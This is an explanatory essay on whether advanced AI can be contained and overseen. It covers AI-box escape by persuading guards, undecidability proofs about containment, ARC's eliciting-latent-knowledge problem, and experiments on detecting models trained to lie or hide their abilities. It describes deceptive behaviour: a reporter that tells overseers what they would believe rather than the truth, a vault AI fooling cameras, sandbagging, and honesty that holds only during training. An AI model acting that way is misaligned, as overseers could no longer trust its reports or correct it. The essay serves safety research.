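Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, think this debate has been too fatalistic about superintelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible even if perfect ones aren't. However intelligent an AI is, it can't escape the limits set by physics, information theory and the theory of computation, so engineers could base safeguards on those limits.

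In an example from cryptography, Alice wants to send Bob a yes or a no, and the two have secretly tossed a coin beforehand. If it came up heads, she sends her real answer, and if tails, the opposite. Someone who intercepts a "yes" but doesn't know how the coin fell learns nothing about her real answer. Even a superintelligence couldn't work it out, because the message alone doesn't contain the information. This is a one-bit version of the one-time pad, which is the last line of defence in an imagined scenario from Vermeer and Heitzenrater. In it, an AI called AIvan tries to read Alice's messages to Bob, and the defenders add more layers as its assumed powers grow, up to inventing new physics. Each layer makes AIvan use more time, energy or computing power and makes detection more likely.

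Such limits work only if people build and use the system correctly. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, was made by humans, yet it reached computers at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI that tries to persuade its guards may fail or give itself away, and that defenders can require several people to approve an action. If three guards each have an independent one in ten chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand.

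MIRI would probably dispute that the guards' failures are independent. If whatever persuades one guard persuades the others too, the chance of persuading them all stays at one in ten. *AGI Ruin* compares people facing a superintelligence to someone in the thirteenth century who studies every part of an air conditioner's design and still doesn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physics they don't know. Human minds may have weaknesses that people know equally little about, and MIRI concludes that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs". The AI-box games can't settle this, because Yudkowsky's rules call for one gatekeeper and mention committees only as a possible variant.

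A more basic reply is that Alice and Bob never ask AIvan for anything. They want to keep a secret from it, and the RAND safeguards suit that purpose. The drug company, however, wants the AI's help, and it can't use cryptography to find out whether a molecule is a slow poison. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. RAND's methods could strengthen the container and the defences of the world outside it without making the channel that the developers opened on purpose any safer.

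Even a container that eventually fails could be worth having. If it holds for a year, researchers have a year to study the system, and detecting one escape attempt might persuade its developers to shut it down. MIRI replies that one careful company's delay doesn't stop its competitors from building an unrestricted system in the meantime. What researchers learn from weaker systems may also fail to apply to the first one that could overpower people, and they might not get a second try. These are good reasons to doubt that the extra time would be enough, but they don't make it worthless. MIRI also wants more time, but through a halt that would bind every company, including those that wouldn't try to contain their systems.

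## Has it been proved that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

MIRI's case against boxing is an informal argument about what people can check. Alfonseca and colleagues instead offer a mathematical proof that nobody can completely contain a superintelligence. Their argument had circulated since 2016 and drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. The central proof is sound, but the task it shows to be impossible is much more demanding than most of what developers mean by containment.

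### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that counts to ten and stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds an exception. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but as of November 2026 nobody had proved the conjecture either. So nobody knows whether this program, which is only a few lines long, ever halts.

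Running a program settles whether it halts only if it does. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a very simple machine, with five internal states, that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Someone who stopped watching after 47 million steps might have concluded that it would run forever.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. If such a procedure existed, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Halt to determine whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If the result is "it halts", Contrary runs forever. If the result is "it runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

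Mathematicians therefore call the halting problem undecidable. Neither faster computers nor greater intelligence would help, because the proof covers any procedure a computer could follow.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They assume that somebody has defined harm exactly. A function, Harm(*R*, *D*), is supposed to return "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. A second function, Control, blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if Harm returns "false".

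To show that a perfect version of Harm can't exist, they take any program *T* and any input *I* and build a program called HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then runs a fixed set of instructions that hurts people. If *T* never finishes, HaltHarm never reaches those instructions, so it is harmless.

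HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could find out whether *T* halts by running the checker on HaltHarm. If *T* is the Goldbach program, the result would settle the conjecture. Since *T* could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Extending the proof from harm to containment requires assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and that the world might present it with any input. Control relies on Harm, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable". No single algorithm can block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Any candidate will give a wrong answer, or no answer, in at least one case. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

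Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to argue that nobody can always tell whether a machine is superintelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs. Two programs can produce the same outputs even though one of them briefly stores a secret in memory, where anyone watching the memory could read it. Whether a machine is contained may therefore depend on how it computes. This is a good objection to using Rice's theorem, but the HaltHarm proof doesn't need that theorem, and Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable.

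### A checker that may say no

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The second requirement makes the task impossible. Without it, a checker could be perfectly safe by refusing everything, and a more useful one could approve whatever it can clear and refuse the rest.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent submit programs to run on its customer database. The harm it wants to prevent is the loss of information that it has no other copy of. Its checker approves a program only if the delete instruction appears nowhere in the text. (Assume that the programming language offers no other way to destroy data.)

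| Program | Would it lose information? | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up this month's invoices | No | Approve |
| Deletes every record | Yes | Refuse |
| Deletes a record only after confirming that an identical one exists | No | Refuse |
| Looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and deletes everything if it finds one | Only if the conjecture is false | Refuse |

The checker never approves a harmful program, but it also rejects the third program, which is harmless and useful, so an employee now has to remove the duplicates by hand. A better checker could approve that program by analyzing its logic. No checker could properly approve the fourth program without a proof of the conjecture, but refusing it doesn't hurt the company, because nobody needs it.

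Pérez-Acle measured how often a similarly crude rule rejects harmless programs, using tiny artificial ones. Of the 2,744 possible programs with three states, 1,850 were harmless, and the rule approved 71.9% of those, rejecting about 520. With five states, it approved only 47.3% of the harmless programs. More careful methods did much better on a different collection, all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. They classified 98.2% of these programs and made no mistakes.

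A checker that never approves a harmful program will always refuse some harmless ones, however much it is improved. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that searches for the checker's approval of itself and does harm if it finds it. The checker can't approve this program, so the program searches forever and does no harm, yet the checker has failed to clear it. Hasan (2026) reaches a related result by another route in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. For any fixed checker that never approves wrongly, there is a level of complexity beyond which it can't certify some harmless cases. Hasan suggests that each case should come with its own proof, much as a theorem in Lean does.

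Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, developers must accept a small but nonzero error rate. This is true of a checker that must always give a verdict. If the checker may refuse programs, all its errors can be refusals of harmless ones, which reduce usefulness but not safety.

### Restricted programs, time limits and walls

Another way round the theorem is to build a system that is easier to judge. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, argues that developers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see that a program written to print "I am not dangerous" and then stop will do so.

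This reply is a little too quick, because HaltHarm is also a particular program, and no checker can judge it correctly on every input. The centre's other point, that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, is stronger. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such limits would make a superintelligence useless against problems like epidemics and poverty. But being able to run any program is different from doing so. For example, a person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but most people never try. The proof doesn't require the machine to be intelligent, so it also applies to an ordinary laptop, which can run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use smartphones every day without a proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They reasonably doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence,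 but that doubt doesn't come from the theorem.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that always halt. Real computers also have limited memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states, so a program that runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without taking new input must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This is little help in practice, because just 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

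A time limit is more practical. If a program may run for only an hour, the overseers can first run it for an hour in a sandbox and see what it does. This gives the right answer if the program receives the same inputs and behaves the same way in both runs. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be right about every program and always be much faster than the sandbox run. If the checker finishes early, a program has time to run it on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

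Short tests work well on programs that nobody designed to beat them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. But a misaligned AI wouldn't write programs at random, and if it knew about the test, it could delay any unsafe behavior until after step 128.

Physical limits and spending limits don't require anyone to decide whether a program is harmful. A computer under a dozen metres of concrete is isolated whatever program it runs. A payment card with a fifty-dollar limit stops an agent from spending sixty dollars without anyone having to predict what it will try to buy. Whether the card's limit holds depends on the bank and its software. The halting problem doesn't affect this, because the limit applies to all purchases, harmful or not.

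In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that checking a restricted machine gives only temporary assurance. An AI that rewrites itself becomes a different machine, and no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Using a second AI as the supervisor doesn't solve this, because it would need a supervisor too. Again, the result is about a checker that must judge every case. A developer could keep running the approved version and install a rewrite only when it comes with a proof of safety, though this would mean turning down some harmless improvements.

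### Chalmers and the leakproof box

Chalmers's remark that a leakproof system is impossible or pointless came from thinking about virtual worlds, not from computability theory. He proposed that developers should first run advanced AI inside a simulated world and study its behaviour before giving it access to the real one. Ideally nothing would leak out, but as soon as the developers look at the simulation, information passes from it into their world and can affect what they do. If they never look, they have no reason to run it.

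This is hard to dispute as a point about perfect isolation, but it gives little indication of how dangerous a small leak would be. A single yes-or-no answer and a year of conversation both count as leaks. Chalmers also expected a far more intelligent system to escape if it wanted to, but that is a prediction about human weakness and doesn't follow from the point about leaks. He still favoured virtual worlds for early systems, as a precaution that might work for a while.

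In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a stricter form of confinement, meant to delay harm while people benefited from the AI. In *The Singularity*, replying to critics, Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis but doubted his advice that nobody should ever release such an AI, even with good reason to think it benign. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

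### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy later argued that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. *On Controllability of AI* concedes that simple systems are controllable. For example, developers can verify every line of a program that plays noughts and crosses. He is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is worthless when the danger is human extinction.

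One of Yampolskiy's arguments begins with a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car could obey literally and stop in the middle of the motorway, or it could pull over at the first safe place. It could guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop, or ignore the order and drive to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do the passenger good. The passenger loses control as the car uses more discretion. Yampolskiy concludes that people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, while people who hand it to the machine no longer have it, so neither arrangement offers both control and safety.

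The example shows that obeying an order can produce a bad result, but not that every mixture of obedience and good results is unacceptable. Most passengers would be content with a car that pulled over at the first safe place, and would still feel in charge.

Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on developers. He points out that nobody has proved the control problem to be solvable. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his book on the subject, reports his view that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible, as two people Yampolskiy quotes point out. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Christiano argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about how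 hard it is, unless they lead to a proof of impossibility.

Demanding complete safety would also rule out aeroplanes and vaccines. Yampolskiy treats superintelligence differently because, he argues, people could not recover from a failure. This argument deserves more weight than his claim of impossibility. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a nearly 10% chance of failing at least once in a century. Someone could therefore oppose building a superintelligence while believing that it could be contained in any given year.

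### What the proofs add to the argument about boxes

MIRI's argument doesn't rely on any of these theorems, and they don't show how likely a disaster is. They do show that no checker, not even a superintelligence, can approve every harmless program and block every harmful one. A better checker therefore can't remove the conflict between usefulness and safety, because blocking every harmful program will always mean that some harmless ones have to wait or go unused. How much that matters depends on whether anyone wanted to run them, which only experience with real programs can show.

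The proofs also assume an exact definition of harm, which developers don't have. In HaltHarm, the harm is a known set of instructions. The drug company with its list of molecules has no such set to look for. The AI's program might just print a number, and whether that number stands for a slow poison depends on human bodies, not on the code.

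## How can the people outside know what is really happening?

The people who run a container see little of what happens inside it directly. They rely on logs, camera images, test results and the system's own answers to decide what the system may do next. If they are wrong about what is happening, they may do the damage themselves. For example, a drug company that wrongly believes a molecule is safe will manufacture it, however strong the walls around the AI that chose it. Containment therefore depends as much on the overseers knowing what is really happening as on the walls.

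Babcock and colleagues require that the system be kept away from its own records, but this doesn't help people understand them. An accurate log of a million actions is of little use to an overseer who can't work out their combined effect. In its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC studies whether people could get the missing facts from the AI, which may know things that its overseers can't see.

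### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, so they build an AI to run it, and they watch the room through a camera.

The core of this AI is a model called the predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owners mark some of these predicted videos as good or bad, and a second model learns to imitate their marks. The AI then searches through many possible series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best mark from this second model. The owners don't have to understand the actions, because they can judge the video.

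The video usually looks good because the machinery has stopped the thief and the diamond is still on its pedestal, but it looks just as good if somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. The AI may be able to stop this thief, but nothing in the search favours doing so, because the photograph gets the same score as the diamond. If letting the thief succeed produces a good picture more reliably, the search will select that. This can happen even if nobody has built an AI that "wants" to deceive its owners.

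The owners can't see the theft, but the predictor's calculations must reflect it somehow. Otherwise the predictor couldn't reliably forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the real one was gone. This information about the theft is the latent knowledge that Christiano and his co-authors want the predictor to report. If the owners could ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

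### Two reporters with the same score

To get such answers, the owners add a component called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope its answers will still be true in cases they can't follow.

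This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps a list of what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up the diamond's position and reports whether it is "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

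| What happens | What people believe after watching | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machinery stops the thief | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| The thief tapes up a photograph, which falls off and reveals an empty pedestal | It is gone | No | No |
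| The thief tapes up a perfect photograph and takes the diamond | It is there | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get all three right, so no score based on those answers can distinguish the reporters. They disagree only about the perfect photograph, which is the case the owners built a reporter to handle.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and a good fake fools them in ten. The human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990. Training would then favour the human simulator because it repeats the labellers' mistakes.

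*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved versions of both points in a mathematical model. If the people or programs grading the answers make mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every system that does as well as possible under that grading is a simulator of the graders. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. The second result applies to training methods that treat all equally capable systems alike. It leaves open whether developers could choose between such systems by looking at how they reach their answers.

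An honest reporter can still be wrong. Friedl and his co-authors give the example of a football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal and makes an honest but false decision. A direct translator would likewise pass on the predictor's mistakes. *Is ELK enough?* argues that with some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would say "yes" no matter where the diamond was, although the plan itself contained enough information to locate it.

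### Three strategies and how they break

ARC studies the problem through a kind of game. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method for training the reporter. Another, the breaker, describes a possible world in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The builder then has to show that the breaker's world doesn't make sense, or propose a different training method.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, but the failure must be clear. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and its calculations must contain the right answer. ARC hoped to find either a strategy that nobody could break or a case that defeats every strategy and shows why the problem is hard. Researchers play the game on paper, so they can try many ideas in the time it would take to test one on a real model.

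One of the builder's ideas is to get better labels. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the videos. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The watchers think of three others, check those, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the watchers will disagree with the operator's label, so training will penalise it.

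The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough watcher, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails later, when the AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows, because even the most thorough human watcher would see nothing wrong. The builder could have AI assistants teach people about transistors. But training a model that predicts well may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain what it has learned. In that case, people would never catch up with the predictor on any budget a competitive developer would accept.

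The builder could instead penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. If the dictionary is short, the penalty favours the direct translator.

The dictionary might not be short. The breaker describes a predictor that represents the room as atoms, or as the fields physicists use to describe them. Translating this into the number of people in the room requires long, intricate rules, so the dictionary could become more complicated than the model of human reasoning. Because the dictionary might grow more complicated with larger predictors while human reasoning does not, the penalty could work on small systems and begin to favour the wrong reporter on large ones.

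A subtler strategy uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to represent the theft before it can finish predicting the video. The direct translator can answer as soon as the computation reaches the theft, while the human simulator apparently needs the predicted video. So the builder penalises reporters according to how much of the predictor's computation they need.

The breaker responds by describing a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. After the rigging, the predictor's computation up to that point is enough to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether they will be right. A reporter that answers according to what people will believe therefore needs less of that computation than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

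ARC still thought the problem might be solvable. Christiano and his co-authors thought that penalizing computing time, and checking whether a reporter's answers were consistent across many situations, might give the direct translator an advantage. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

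In early 2022 ARC invited outsiders to play the builder, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived all its published counterexamples. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. A proposal could win without solving the problem if ARC needed a new assumption to break it, and ARC found one for each main family of winning ideas.

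One prize went to a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief raises a screen, showing a film of the diamond, in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up in the first theft and half as long in each theft after that. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames of the video and nobody can see it. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the direct translator's answer is "gone" for both, but the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "gone" to "there".

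ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the stored data but can reverse the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply, so it would receive the penalty meant for a dishonest one.

Other winners proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that honest translation was the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system which learns honesty early will keep it. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting. The reporter must then learn a new translation, and it may be easier to simulate a person instead.

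ARC had already considered most of the approaches submitted, so the contest produced fewer new directions than the number of entries suggests. The contest also showed that the better proposals fail only if several unfavourable assumptions are all true at once. This is mildly reassuring about real systems, but not a guarantee. ARC later turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model reaches a normal-looking prediction for an unusual reason.

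### Does the problem matter in practice?

These counterexamples are all hypothetical, and ordinary training might produce an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which describes the bad cases as situations that "may or may not come up in practice".

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for studying them anyway. The first is that a method that works only while people can keep up with AI could fail soon after they no longer can, leaving little time to find another. The second is that optimists already rely on the problem being solved somehow. Some expect honest reporting to turn out to be easy, and others expect weaker AI systems, whose work people can check, to find a solution before anyone needs it. Nobody the three had spoken to thought the problem would be real but safe to leave unsolved.

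These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't show how often real reporters would fail. A company deciding whether to release a system next month needs an estimate of that failure rate, which a counterexample can't provide.

A more practical suggestion is to use better sensors, such as scales under the pedestal or more cameras. Christiano and his co-authors agree this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

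The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines some cleverer versions. The owners might hide a second set of sensors and leave those sensors' readings out of the predictor's training. But the AI might infer that the hidden sensors exist, perhaps from the owners' past behaviour. A human simulator could then predict what people would conclude from all the sensors together.

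Another version has the owners inspect the room afterwards, with a second AI searching for a short series of steps that would expose any tampering. They treat the room as suspicious if such a series exists. ARC's counterexample uses some simple arithmetic. Suppose that a cover-up which takes *N* steps to expose takes

10*N* + 100

steps to carry out. A cover-up of 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, which is what the owners want. But one of 2,100 steps takes 200 to expose. The second AI could make even an untouched room look suspicious in a little over 100 steps, by tampering with it. By this test, the room with the most thoroughly hidden theft looks safer than a room where nothing has happened.

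ARC says that these proposals may work as hoped in practice. Extra sensors are cheap compared with most of the things they protect, and the system has to fool all of them to hide what happened. Their readings are much weaker evidence if the system can reach the sensors or predict what they will show.

Some critics doubt that "what the model knows" means anything definite. A predictor is an enormous collection of numbers, none of them labeled "diamond stolen". Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until somebody has solved the problem, so they rely on clear cases.

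In one of their examples, a person sits on a chair at 7:05 and sees what looks like the same chair a minute later. If someone has secretly replaced it with an identical one, the statement "the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false, even if the AI thinks in terms of fundamental fields and has no concept of a chair. Roughly, they would say that the AI knows about the swap if something in its calculations reliably tracks the swap and improves its predictions for that reason. They argue that every strategy so far fails in cases where almost everyone would agree that the AI knew, so the borderline cases can be left for later.

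In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Charlie Steiner worried that this treats human concepts as simpler than they are. Whether something counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and a powerful search might find the situations where their thinking breaks down. ARC's informal approach is enough to show that a strategy has failed, but it is less satisfactory for showing that one has succeeded, because somebody would then have to define success in the difficult cases. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proofs by assuming that the AI and the people divide the world into the same variables. ARC's report uses the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding the match when they don't.

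### What experiments have found

Researchers have begun to test how well they can elicit knowledge from real models. These tests are easier than the vault in one important respect, because the researchers already know the right answers.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but said it didn't know the user's gender. The researchers then tested ways to help another AI guess the secret. The most successful methods did not read the model's internal calculations. This is slightly surprising, since ARC suspected that a full solution would have to look inside the model. But a secret planted by researchers may be easier to bring out than one a model acquired by itself.

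*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines a less artificial case. Chinese developers train their language models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give true ones, so they evidently contain at least some of the facts. The researchers tested two models on 90 questions about censored subjects. Training the models further to be honest about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers. When asked to judge their own answers, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. No method eliminated all the falsehoods.

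Honesty carried over from one subject to another in this experiment, which is encouraging because the simplest strategy for the vault relies on something similar. But the researchers could check the answers about Tiananmen because the facts are well known outside China. The owners of the vault need honesty to carry over to facts that nobody can check, and this experiment couldn't test that.

Tests of lie detectors have been more discouraging. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried four detectors on 31 models they had instructed to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as their real mathematical ability, and tried the detectors on those.

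The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Their median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when the researchers told the original models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The fourth detector is another AI that reads the model's written reasoning. It scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

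Cooney and colleagues also found a weakness in earlier experiments that gives some support to the critics of "knowledge". If a model is trained to say that the sky is green, it may still believe the sky is blue, it may have changed its belief, or it may have learned to produce the words as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had built for such tests and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a detector that found no lie in those models may have been right.

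The researchers checked their own models by looking for the hidden belief in tasks outside the training. A model trained to believe that its user is a woman might choose feminine word forms when translating the user's sentence into French, even though it denies knowing the user's gender. Versions of the better of their two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of such tasks. Like ARC's informal test, this check looks for knowledge in how the model uses it. It works only when the researchers already know which belief to look for.

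*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to draw out what a model knows. Developers train the model with evaluators ranging from poor to good and tell it how good each one is. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. During its contest, ARC considered a similar idea, that a model could learn from increasingly careful overseers and then extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC objected that the model might behave badly when asked to answer for an overseer who could never have produced any of its training examples. Developers could test the extrapolation by holding back their best evaluators from training and comparing the model's answers with theirs, but they have no ideal evaluator to compare against.

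## How does ARC try to detect reports that do not match reality?

Training a reporter on human labels may produce one that describes what people would believe rather than what is true, and a better score on those labels won't reveal the mistake. After its 2021 report, ARC began to look for a method that doesn't rely on the model's answers. Normally, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because a diamond will be in front of the camera. If it forecasts the same picture for a different reason, the owners should be suspicious, even if they don't know what that reason is.

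### The usual reason for a normal picture

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a two-step method. The owners first gather cases in which they are sure the diamond stayed where it was, and look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. The explanation has to be "mechanistic", meaning it refers to the predictor's own calculations and not to the training that shaped them. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light bounces off the diamond's atoms, which keep the same arrangement over time. For each new case, the owners then check whether this explanation still accounts for the forecast.

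A thief could swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The picture wouldn't change, but the normal explanation for it would no longer hold, because the camera would be filming different atoms. The fake would look right only because somebody built it to. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the check. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances can't move its atoms, whereas the swap is a very large disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

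In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be a number that the model produces in case *x*, such as how confidently it forecasts a diamond, and let *E*[*f*] be the average of that number over the trusted cases. For a new case *x*′, the method divides the difference

*f*(*x*′) − *E*[*f*]

into a part that the usual reasons account for and a remainder. A large remainder sets off an alarm.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs rather than unusual ways of reaching a forecast. A visitor in carnival costume is an unusual input, but the predictor may handle it in the usual way. A thief dressed as the regular cleaner may look ordinary and still cause the predictor to reach its forecast in a new way.

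ARC hoped that the same check would catch a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty helps it survive. During training, the model's answers would depend on the facts. If it began to lie after its release, a different mechanism would produce its answers, which would then depend on what it wanted people to believe.

Researchers can practise on harmless examples. When a language model writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, the cause may be that the model itself lacks the answer, or that it represents the character as not knowing it. Researchers who can't tell these two mechanisms apart are unlikely to do better when the case involves a theft.

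### Arguments that fall short of proof

To automate this, ARC needs a definition of "explanation" that a computer can apply. Proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove that the billions of numbers in a large network lead it to predict that objects stay put. ARC works on heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate based on what someone has noticed so far and are revised when someone notices more.

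ARC's basic rule is the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason not to. If each of two cameras goes dark in 1% of hours, the rule predicts that both will be dark in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of hours. If both are actually dark in 0.5% of hours, that is fifty times the prediction and needs an explanation. Perhaps the cameras share a power supply that fails in 0.5% of hours. An argument that includes the power supply predicts almost exactly the right figure.

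Mathematicians reason in a similar way about Goldbach's conjecture. To estimate the number of ways to write 1,000,000 as the sum of two primes, they can start with the known density of primes and treat the two numbers in each pair as independent. This gives about 3,100. But if one number in a pair is odd, the other must be odd too, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general, so the estimate rises to about 6,200. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes bring it down to about 5,400. This is very close to the true number, 5,402, although the argument doesn't prove the conjecture.

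ARC's programme assumes that such arguments exist for everything a computer does. Christiano (2026) points out in *Returning to ARC* that people who simulate billiard balls or count primes are often surprised by the result, but that in essentially every case somebody has eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks are the obvious exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing the model. Christiano believes that neural networks differ from the other cases only in their complexity.

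If so, an explanation of a large network might be as long as the network, and no person could read it. ARC therefore wants explanations in a formal language, along with an algorithm that uses them to produce estimates. Most other research on the insides of networks aims for explanations that people can understand, at least in part.

### Tests of measurement tampering

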